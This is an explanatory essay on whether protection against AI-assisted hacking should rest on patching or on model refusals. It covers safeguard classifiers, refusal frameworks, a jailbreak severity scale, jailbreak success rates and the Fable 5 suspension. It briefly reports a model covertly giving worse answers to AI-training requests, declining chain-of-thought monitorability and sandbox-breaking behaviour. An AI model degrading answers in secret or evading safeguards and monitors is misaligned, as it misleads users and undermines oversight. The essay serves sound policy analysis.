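# Patching or Refusal: Where Protection Against AI-Assisted Hacking Should Sit

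## Software flaws, exploits and the two places to intervene

AI-assisted hacking is the use of AI models to find flaws in software, write code that exploits them, or attack computer networks. The same abilities help defenders, who must find flaws before they can repair them. There are two main places to prevent the harm. The developer of a model can train it to decline dangerous requests and run a second system that blocks them. The people who make and run the affected software can repair it before attackers exploit it. Both approaches have drawbacks and sometimes fail, so it matters how much protection depends on each.

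### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should not allow, such as reading another customer's records or taking control of the machine. An exploit is working code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause damage. A patch is a change that removes the vulnerability. Suppose a company has sold a million front-door locks of one design, and a weakness in the design lets a person open the door without the key. The weakness is the vulnerability, and a piece of metal cut to the right shape to open the lock is the exploit. The patch is a better cylinder that the company posts to its customers. Each lock remains vulnerable until its owner fits the new cylinder. In software, the delay between a patch's release and its installation is called patch latency.

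The weakness is a zero-day while the company has no new cylinder to send, and an n-day once the cylinders are in the post but many remain unopened. People use these terms loosely. *Improving Definitions of Common Terms*, from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, gives three common definitions of "zero day exploit". *Zero-Day Attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, bases its definition on whether the flaw was previously unknown, while TechTarget's *zero-day vulnerability* says a flaw becomes an n-day when it becomes public. But a defender's options change when a fix exists, so the useful distinction is between flaws with no released fix (zero-days) and flaws whose fix is public but not yet installed everywhere (n-days).

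A CVE is the public identifier of a known vulnerability. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that publicly disclosed vulnerabilities passed 100,000 for the year on 13 November 2026, more than double the total for 2025. Many CVEs carry a severity score from 0 to 10, which combines how easy the flaw is to exploit with how much damage would follow. The score is not a forecast of attacks. Cisco Talos (2026), the security research arm of the network company Cisco, looked at roughly 3,700 CVEs with scores of 9 or more and found that 95% had an estimated chance of exploitation below 5%. Only 32 had an estimated chance of at least 50%, and 25 of those were already in the KEV catalog, the US government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used.

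Unlike a burglar picking locks, who has to walk to each door, an attacker can copy an exploit for free and run it against thousands of machines in an afternoon. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research institute IAPS, points out that in 2021 a single flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, could put millions of systems at risk overnight.

### From flaw to harm

A software flaw causes harm only after someone finds it, someone builds an exploit for it, and the exploit reaches an unpatched system. Safeguards on AI models act mainly on the first two steps. Anthropic says its safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a publicly available model, aim to stop it from generating exploits and from finding flaws that other widely available models could not find. The company also blocks help with running an intrusion, so the safeguards extend somewhat beyond the first two steps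 when an attacker wants the model to do that work too. Patching acts on the last step by removing the flaw, so an exploit for it no longer works, regardless of who wrote it or what tool they used.

An AI developer's safeguard covers all the world's software at once, but only against people who use that developer's model. It has no effect on a skilled human working alone, or on someone with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. A patch covers only one flaw on one machine, but it protects against anyone who tries to exploit that flaw.

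The quantity that connects them is the exposure window: the time from the first working exploit to the installed fix. Call the day of the first working exploit E, the day on which the maintainer (the person or organisation that looks after the software) releases the fix F, and the patch latency on a given system L. The window for that system is then

W = F + L − E,

or zero if the fix goes in before any exploit exists. Say a maintainer releases a fix on day 0 and a hospital installs it on day 30. If the first exploit appears on day 20, the hospital has ten days of exposure. If the exploit appears on day 1, it has 29, though the hospital has done nothing differently. And if an attacker had a working exploit 40 days before the fix came out, the window is 70 days, most of which the hospital could not have shortened by patching faster. Safeguards work by pushing E later. Faster repair brings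 F forward, and faster installation cuts L.

AI has greatly shortened the time needed to write an exploit. Axios reported in *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) that Anthropic's Mythos model produced eight distinct exploits in a test on 21 flaws in the core of an operating system, and the slowest took about 5.7 hours. Cisco Talos puts the standard patch cycle in large organisations at 30 to 90 days. When an exploit takes six hours and a patch takes 30 days, the exposure window is nearly as long as the patch latency. Defenders have mostly lost the head start they used to get from the difficulty of writing exploits, at least for flaws that such a model can exploit.

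Defenders seldom know E, because attackers do not announce their exploits, so estimates of the window usually start from the first attack that somebody noticed and come out too short. Some sources also use similar terms for a different period. *Explaining Security Lingo*, a guide from the software company Red Hat, uses "vulnerability window" for a period that ordinarily runs from the publication of a flaw to the availability of a fix, which leaves out the time customers take to install it. Yet most cyberattacks, according to Axios, target known vulnerabilities that companies have not patched. Companies leave them unpatched partly because IT teams have to test a patch before they trust it and many fixes require downtime.

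### Why reporting flaws counted as a public good

Security researchers have long treated finding and reporting flaws, even in other people's products, as a service to everyone. They reason that a flaw exists whether or not anyone reports it, so if one researcher keeps quiet, the next person to find it may be less scrupulous. A report to the maintainer can lead to one fix that protects every user. To keep attackers from benefiting in the meantime, researchers developed coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maintainer privately and publish details only after a set time or once a fix is out. CERT/CC's guide to the practice lists its goals as limiting attackers' advantage over defenders, reducing the number of vulnerable systems as quickly as possible, and lessening the impact of attacks. In explaining why it does not block all vulnerability finding, Anthropic cites both this tradition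 and the US government's view that responsible disclosure is, in the vast majority of cases, "clearly in the national interest".

AI has provided strong examples for this side of the argument. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, so they could secure their software. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the maintainers have patched both flaws.

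But the traditional argument depends on the fix reaching users before the exploit does, a premise that was easy to overlook while it held. Anthropic concedes that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report or from the patch. That mattered less when few experts could build one and the work took them a long time. The same shortage of experts that left flaws undiscovered for decades also limited how many people could take advantage of a report. When exploits arrive in hours, a report is still worth making because the flaw is still there, but its benefit depends far more on how fast maintainers release fixes and owners install them.

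### What models can do as of December 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated computer networks and gives models a goal to achieve inside them. On 1 December it reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), that two OpenAI models had taken over the hardest of these networks in every completed run. The network, Zero Energy, imitates one belonging to a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI spent five months building and securing it with a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, it had no deliberately planted way in.

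GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished; an unrelated technical fault ended the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. In April the same institute, AISI, had reported the first success by any model on a small, weakly defended network with a planted route, and noted that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

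The conditions of the test matter a good deal for what one can conclude:

- AISI switched the models' cyber safeguards off. The results do not describe what a member of the public could do with the released product.
- The network had automated protection software but no active defenders. Nobody, human or AI, was watching for an intruder or responding to one.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's own description of the starting point as "assumed compromise", as though an attacker already had a foothold.
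- The machines ran a set of patches from before September 2026, and AISI had turned off some built-in Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists both, along with the network's small size and its lack of cloud systems and real users.

This result is quite good evidence of the capabilities an attacker could have if the safeguards failed or were never there, which is the more relevant question here. It is not evidence that a stranger with a subscription can break into a well-run company. AISI regards the result as a lower bound on the models' ability. However, the network's patches were old, so the test does not establish how the models would have done against a fully up-to-date copy of the same network.

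The absence of defenders may matter as much as anything else on the list. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security testing firm Irregular, reports that the model had an average success rate of 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but only 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular also found that the model could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". This seems to conflict with AISI's result, perhaps because of the head start in AISI's test or because the two organisations mean different things by "hardened".

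Those scores illustrate that finding a flaw, building an exploit and running an attack are separate skills, and a model can improve at one without improving much at the others. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview and found a large advance in building exploits, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but an unclear gain in finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 notable organisations rose to 262% above the 2025 baseline in May, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and earlier models with that budget might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited code library. IAPS interprets the assessments differently and concludes that the model's main advance was in finding flaws. Epoch AI's interpretation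 seems safer because Epoch AI tries to separate the model's skill from the money spent on using it.

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that their chief concern in Anthropic's internal tests was the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into the components of an exploit and combine those into complete attacks. OpenAI's "Critical" risk threshold also depends on more than finding vulnerabilities. A model can reach it either by developing working zero-day exploits for many well-defended systems without human help, or by devising and executing a new kind of attack from a high-level goal. Because finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them are separate skills, a developer can at least try to let defenders use a model to find vulnerabilities without letting it help exploit them.

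### The question

The dispute over patching and refusal is about whether the people responsible for one protection may rely on the other when theirs fails. Hardly anyone proposes to give up either, and there is no serious case for leaving software flaws unfixed because models refuse to exploit them, or for removing every model safeguard because patches exist.

If defenders can count on AI developers to block attackers' requests, a hospital can wait for its next maintenance period to install a patch, and a volunteer maintainer can take some weeks over a difficult fix, because few attackers will have a capable model in the meantime. But the safeguards must then withstand determined people, and developers will have to set them strictly enough to turn away many defenders with legitimate work to do. If developers can instead count on the flaws their models find being patched quickly, they can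 let more requests through. But every owner of a computer system must then be ready for an attacker whose model has no restrictions.

Attacks in late 2026 give some support to the second arrangement. In September, Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) noted that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), by 24 November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the rise largely to freely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The same article reported that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that good security practice could have prevented nearly all of what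 the agency saw. Stricter refusals in the leading commercial models would have done little against attackers who run open ones. However, these are only the attacks the NCSC knows about, and it describes the current tools as noisy and easy to detect. An attacker with a stronger model and an undiscovered flaw would be harder to detect, and software owners could not patch the flaw until the maintainer had written a fix.

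## How model safeguards decide which security requests to block

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners for defensive work, and Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards. Fable 5 users therefore lack the full hacking ability of Mythos 5 mostly because the safeguards block some requests. Anthropic has published a good deal about how it decides which requests to block, so this section uses Fable 5 as its main example.

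### The path of a request

When a programmer pastes the code of an online shop into Fable 5 and asks it to look for security flaws, the first safeguard is the model's training, which teaches it to decline dangerous requests. The second is a set of classifiers, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as smaller AI systems that check both the user's request and the model's answer. Checking the answer is useful because an innocent-looking question can lead to a harmful answer.

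The classifier check has two stages, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. A probe first screens the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) for signs of misuse, and a classifier then makes the final decision on whatever the probe flags. Developers usually choose this kind of design to save computation, since they can run a simple check on everything and a more careful one on a small share of the traffic.

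If the classifier blocks the request, the programmer sees a notice and a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, so a blocked programmer often gets a weaker answer rather than no answer. Without the notice, the programmer might trust the weaker model's scan and conclude that the code was clean when the stronger model would have found a flaw. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes how Fable 5 at first gave worse answers to people who wanted help training advanced AI models, without telling them. After strong criticism, Anthropic began openly handing those requests to Opus 4.8.

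The remaining layers go beyond individual requests. Access controls determine who can use which model, and organisations that pass a verification program can get the less restricted Mythos. Anthropic also monitors usage afterwards for patterns of misuse. This can catch a person whose requests each looked harmless, though by then the model has already answered. Anthropic does not consider any single layer sufficient, and relies on an attacker having to get past several.

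### Four categories and a safety margin

Fable 5's classifiers sort security requests into four categories, ranging from clearly dangerous to clearly harmless. The table gives two examples for each category, taken from Anthropic's much longer lists.

| Category | Two examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files for extortion; sabotaging power or water systems | Block all |
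| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, in which a specialist attacks a client's systems to find weak points; building exploits | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find; scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Fixing a flaw that someone has already identified; installing patches | Allow, apart from mistakes |

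Prohibited requests involve techniques that are far more useful to attackers than to defenders. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of these techniques, such as evading detection software to test whether it works, but it blocks requests for them because they can do so much damage and are so common in real attacks.

The high-risk category is harder to justify to security professionals, because it covers much of their job. Anthropic says the legitimate and harmful versions of this work differ in who does it and with whose permission, and that it will block both until it can better limit access to people it can trust.

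The programmer with the online shop probably falls into the low-risk category. Anthropic does not consider such requests very worrying, but it blocks many of them on purpose. A classifier sometimes blocks honest users and sometimes lets attackers through, and its developer can choose which mistake it makes more often. Say 1,000 people send ambiguous requests and ten of them are attackers. One setting might stop nine attackers and turn away 50 honest users, while a stricter one stops all ten and turns away 300. The safety margin is the range of probably harmless requests that the developer blocks so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It expected the false positives to frustrate users, but accepted them so that it could offer the model's other abilities to everyone.

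The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get past a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks unlock only one specific behaviour, and if that behaviour lies inside the margin, it was very unlikely to be harmful. Widening the margin mainly helps against these mildest jailbreaks. A narrow harmful jailbreak reaches past the margin to one dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours and defeats the classifier however cautiously the developer has set it.

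### Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's current safeguards

Anthropic kept this structure when it released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) again describes one underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the public version. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% in early testing compared with Fable 5.1. The classifiers still block penetration testing and exploit building, and Opus 4.8 still answers the blocked cybersecurity requests.

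Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If that is true and users' requests stayed roughly the same, around three in five of the earlier cybersecurity blocks had added no protection. This is plausible for a model with such a wide margin, but the drop in blocks doesn't prove it, because blocks would also fall if the classifier had started to miss more attacks. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing how many harmful requests now get through.

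OpenAI uses similar layers. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, lists alignment (training a model to behave as intended), isolated computing environments, blocking safeguards, and monitoring. The isolated environments are meant to contain models during research, so they do little about customers' requests. The other three correspond fairly closely to Anthropic's refusal training, classifiers and later analysis. OpenAI now monitors most internal and external uses of its models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

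One part of that monitoring, reading a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers), may be getting harder. In August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced more chain-of-thought monitoring, but InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own documentation for Astra reports a substantial decline in how well it works. Such monitoring is probably better at catching a model's own misbehaviour than a user who lies about a purpose, so the decline may have a modest effect on request blocking.

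OpenAI also separates public access from full access. Before Astra's launch, Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that OpenAI would release the model broadly but give only a limited group of testers its full power. In November OpenAI added a separate product for security work, GPT-6 Cyber. In June Understanding AI judged Fable 5's filters "almost certainly stricter than any other frontier model", but that was before Astra launched and before blocks dropped sharply with Fable 5.2, so it is hard to say which company is stricter today.

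### Why the wording reveals so little

A penetration tester working under contract and a criminal attacking the same company can type identical requests. Only the tester has the owner's permission, but the text of a request can't establish this, because the criminal can claim to have permission and the tester may not think to mention it.

A safeguard that relies on a user's stated purpose will be easy to mislead and unfair to people who explain little. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) found in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that three leading models refused one request and complied with another that asked for the same actions but had a different introduction. They conclude that a refusal policy should judge a request by the technical work it involves and ignore the user's stated reasons.

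Their alternative rests on five properties, which the team, most of whom work at the testing firm Irregular, developed by trial and error. Security experts wrote harmless, ambiguous and malicious requests and labelled them without considering stated intent. They then looked for pairs that had the same labels but seemed to deserve different treatment. Each pair revealed something the labels had missed, and the team revised the properties until it could find no more obvious counterexamples.

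The properties feed into two estimates. For the danger of a single answer, the reasoning is

added harm = (increase in the chance that an attack succeeds) × (harm if it succeeds).

The first factor is how much an answer would help an attacker, and the second is offensive risk. Two properties together help to estimate the first. Offensive action contribution is how much of the attack the answer would carry out, and technical complexity is how much expertise the same work would take without the model. An answer adds little if it does most of the work on a task that any novice could manage alone.

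To estimate defensive value, the framework combines how much an answer could improve someone's security with how often legitimate users ask for it. Linder and colleagues deliberately assess benefit over the whole population but danger one answer at a time, because defensive value builds up across many ordinary users, while a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the damage.

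Two harmless requests illustrate this. A programmer asks a model to check a private codebase for syntax errors and unused components, and then to check the same codebase for the most common kinds of security flaw. The contribution ratings in the table below come from Linder and colleagues, who also rate a close variant of the security check that asks for fixes as "quite common". The remaining ratings are plausible applications of their definitions.

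| Property | What it measures | Syntax check | Security check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | Share of an attack that the answer would carry out | None or almost none | Minimal |
| Offensive risk | Likely harm if the user is an attacker | Negligible | Low |
| Technical complexity | Security expertise the answer displays | Non-expert | A few years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | Possible improvement in security | Negligible | Moderate or better |
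| Expected frequency among legitimate users | How often honest users ask for this | Extremely common | Quite common |

The security check scores slightly higher on danger, since an attacker could use the results, but also much higher on benefit. A policy based only on danger would rank it as the more suspect of the two requests and ignore the benefit that justifies allowing it. If the programmer also asked for a working exploit for each flaw, the model's contribution would rise from minimal to meaningful. Fable 5's categories divide at almost the same point, with ordinary flaw-finding classed as low-risk and exploit building as high-risk.

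The framework does not specify where an organisation should set its limits. The strictest of its three sample policies allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. It would allow the security check but, read literally, would refuse the syntax check, which has little or no defensive benefit. The policy would therefore need an earlier step that lets through requests unrelated to security. Linder and colleagues describe this policy as certain to be too restrictive.

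There are bigger problems in practice. Someone has to rate each request, and the framework provides no automatic way to do it. Even experts disagreed about some ratings, including how much experience one task required. The framework also treats each request in isolation, so an attacker can split a large job into pieces that each look minor. For this reason, Linder and colleagues consider their method necessary but not sufficient, and want developers to combine it with checks that follow a user across many requests. They also suggest being more permissive with users who have verified their identity, which would supply some of the context missing from a request's wording.

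### Capability gain and the severity of a jailbreak

A developer that knows what a request would produce still has to decide how much the answer matters. Anthropic's main measure is capability gain, which is what a model gives an attacker beyond the tools already available. This is roughly similar to technical complexity in the five-property framework, but unlike technical complexity, capability gain changes when a new tool comes out.

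The measure is central to the draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which Anthropic is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. There was previously no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was, so a developer and a government could look at the same report and reach very different conclusions. The draft scores each jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is highest when the output matches a domain expert's work, or greatly speeds up an expert, and could have severe consequences. It is lower if the model produces many wrong results and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good ones.
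- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets the full score.

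The sum gives a provisional level: 0 for informational, 1 for low, 2 for medium, 3 for high and 4 for critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak stays at level 0, even if it is public and anyone can use it.

Because the scores are added, a well-known, easy jailbreak with a small capability gain could outrank an obscure, difficult one with a large gain, even though the second might do far more damage in the hands of a capable group. The draft partly corrects for this by allowing reviewers to raise the provisional level but not lower it. They may raise it, for instance, when even an unreliable technique has revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software.

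Anthropic's draft illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, the 2021 flaw in the Log4j software. The draft would treat a jailbreak as serious if it had got a model to identify the flaw in December 2021, when no other model or tool could, because the attacker would have learned of a way into a huge number of systems before their owners could respond. A jailbreak that produces the same output today has zero capability gain and a severity of level 0, because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it.

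A server that still runs the old version of Log4j is as vulnerable to Log4Shell as it was in 2021. The zero means that blocking the model's answer would not protect that server, because an attacker can get the same information from an ordinary scanner, so only the owner can protect it by installing the patch.

### What the blocking rule assumes about patching

The same logic lies behind Fable 5's rule against building exploits and against what Anthropic calls high-uplift vulnerability finding, which means finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find. Anthropic says it is beneficial for Fable 5 to find and fix flaws that many models can find.

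Two separate arguments support this exception. The first is that a block would achieve little because the attacker could use a different model, which is true whether or not anyone fixes the flaw. The second is the traditional case for reporting flaws, which depends on someone writing a fix and the owners installing it. So Anthropic already relies on patching as the main protection against ordinary flaws. The safeguards are meant to address extraordinary flaws and to make exploits harder to obtain until a patch is in place.

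The exception is hard to apply because a request to scan code looks the same whether the code contains an ordinary flaw or one that only a handful of experts could find, and a classifier cannot directly determine what every other model would have found. This may be part of the reason Anthropic blocks so many low-risk requests. The handover to Opus 4.8 is a fairly elegant way around the problem. Opus 4.8 is itself widely available, so a flaw it finds easily is not high-uplift by Anthropic's definition. When a scan goes to this weaker model, the defender can still learn about many ordinary flaws but not the extraordinary ones, and no one has to decide in advance which are present.

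Exploit building gets no such exception, because a public report or a patch can already give attackers a starting point. Anthropic is willing to block it even when the capability gain is very small. The jailbreak behind Fable 5's suspension in June 2026 led the model to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration, but it still trained a new classifier to block the technique.

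Where Anthropic draws the line on finding flaws also depends on what other companies do. In June, Anthropic predicted that competitors could release Mythos-class models with fewer protections, SC Media reported. Once such a model is widely available, the flaws it can easily find no longer count as high-uplift, and under its own rule Anthropic would have less reason to stop Fable from finding them. Owners of the affected software would then have to rely on patches for flaws that the safeguards had helped keep from attackers.

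## What safeguards keep from attackers and what they cost defenders

A safeguard on an AI model is worthwhile if it denies attackers something they could not easily get elsewhere and does not hinder honest users more than it hinders attackers. Developers publish a fair amount about how well their safeguards resist attack but much less about how often those safeguards block legitimate security work, so the evidence about the burden on defenders is weaker.

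### How well safeguards withstand jailbreaks

In April 2026 AISI's testers developed a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, and a configuration problem later kept them from verifying OpenAI's final fix, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The testers were specialists, so an ordinary criminal would probably have needed longer, but six hours of work is not much of an obstacle to a well-funded group.

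OpenAI's newer models are better at resisting attempts to get past their refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on a fixed set of cybersecurity prompts that other AI systems wrote for this purpose. GPT-5.5 refused 57.0% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol 59.0% and GPT-6 Astra 91.5%. The prompts were designed to defeat OpenAI's earlier models, which makes those models look worse than they would in ordinary use. Half of the prompts came from an attacking system that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise prompts from systems it had trained against.

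An attacker who fails can try again, which makes 8.5% less reassuring than it looks. If each attempt had the same independent chance q of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is 8.5% and attempts are independent, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a request that the model firmly refuses in one form may fail in every form. The test also measured only the model's own refusals, not the released product's classifiers and account checks, which would probably detect someone making many attempts.

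OpenAI separately tested the full set of safeguards. Four private testing firms looked for jailbreaks, with more information than ordinary customers get about what was blocking them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which were that it unlock forbidden behaviour and leave the model skilled enough to carry it out. OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploit development, and the company added protections against them. One part of that search used an estimated 200,000 hours of data-centre chip time, but that figure is weak evidence of how much computing an attacker would need.

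OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model of this kind. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make a model fully resistant, although nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by the end of June. Leading models seem to have become much harder to jailbreak since April, but most of the evidence comes from tests that the developers ran or commissioned. AISI's December results for Astra don't show how well its cyber safeguards resist jailbreaks, because AISI had turned them off.

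### The suspension of Fable 5

The jailbreak with the most serious consequences so far was a mild one that researchers at Amazon found soon after Fable 5's release. It got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and demonstrate one exploit. The researchers' report reached the US government, which applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after the release.

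The order required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, the company suspended both models for everyone. According to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*, officials saw export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse while Anthropic dealt with the problem. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration hoped the flaw would be fixed and Fable returned to general release.

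On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. By then Anthropic's new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also raised more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, examined the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both versions extraordinarily strong.

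Anthropic also checked what the jailbreak had revealed and found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, and the government and Amazon had the same report and could compare the models' findings against it.

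If the finding is right, the technique would be only level 0 on Anthropic's draft severity scale. An attacker blocked by the new classifier could download Kimi K2.7 and get the same list of flaws. But the classifier does burden programmers whose ordinary debugging requests now set it off. The government could not have known this on 12 June, and a quick precaution against an unfamiliar and very capable model is easy to defend. The lasting part of the settlement is harder to defend, because it subjects honest users to more false alarms in order to withhold information that attackers can get from another model.

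The suspension also hindered defensive work. For two weeks, none of the vetted partners who had been using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws had access to it.

### How far behind open-weight models are

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that monitoring, classifiers and account bans all require control over access to the model, and the developer of an open-weight model gives up that control. Refusal training stays in the downloaded copy, but users with the parameters can often remove it easily. The developer also cannot recall a model after discovering that it is more dangerous than expected.

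Some of these models have few safeguards to remove. CAISI found that the safeguards on GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, allow it to help develop exploits. The nonprofit SaferAI found that the model refused none of its offensive cybersecurity tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The model's successor, GLM-5.3, is nearly as good at hacking as US models, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai presents GLM-5.3 as a benefit to defenders and acknowledges that the company cannot control how people modify or use it.

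The protection a closed model's safeguards can offer depends on how long open-weight models take to catch up. Epoch AI's most recent estimate, published in October, is Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which reports that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had put the lag for GLM-5.2 at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for models released through most of 2025. The lag is shorter outside cybersecurity. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated it at 93 days on general benchmarks as of 3 December.

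| Estimate | Open-weight model | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | 70 separate security tasks |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | Attacks on simulated networks |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI's cybersecurity index |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months | General benchmarks |

AISI gives less weight to its network result because it is based on fewer tests. A model may also stall in a simulated network because it loses track of a long plan rather than because it lacks hacking skill. CAISI's assessment supports the shorter figure, since CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

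The October figure does not show that the gap widened over the summer, because Epoch AI and AISI measure different things. The gap could still widen, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight developers will reproduce them. In a joint assessment in July, AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3, another leading Chinese model, still trailed the best closed US models. If a lag of six to seven months held, a model with roughly the ability of GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, would be available for download around March or April 2027.

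### Why a lag means that refusals buy time

A closed model's safeguards can delay the first working exploit, but by no more than the lag between closed and open-weight models. They hardly delay it at all for a flaw that open-weight models can already find and exploit.

Suppose a new closed model could find and exploit a certain flaw on day 1, and an open-weight model could do the same on day 200. A defender with access to the closed model reports the flaw, the maintainer releases a fix on day 40, and a hospital installs it on day 100. Without safeguards on the closed model, attackers could use it from day 1, and the hospital would be exposed to AI-built exploits for 99 days. If the safeguards held, the hospital would not be exposed to them at all. A second hospital takes a year to install the same fix, finishing on day 405. Safeguards would reduce its exposure from 404 days to 205, still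 more than six months.

The delay fully protects the first hospital because the hospital used the time to patch. A lag of six to seven months is long enough to be useful, since large organisations ordinarily take 30 to 90 days to install a patch. But the lag starts when the closed model appears, and defenders use part of it to find the flaw and write the fix. The example assumes that no human expert finds the flaw first and that nobody jailbreaks the closed model.

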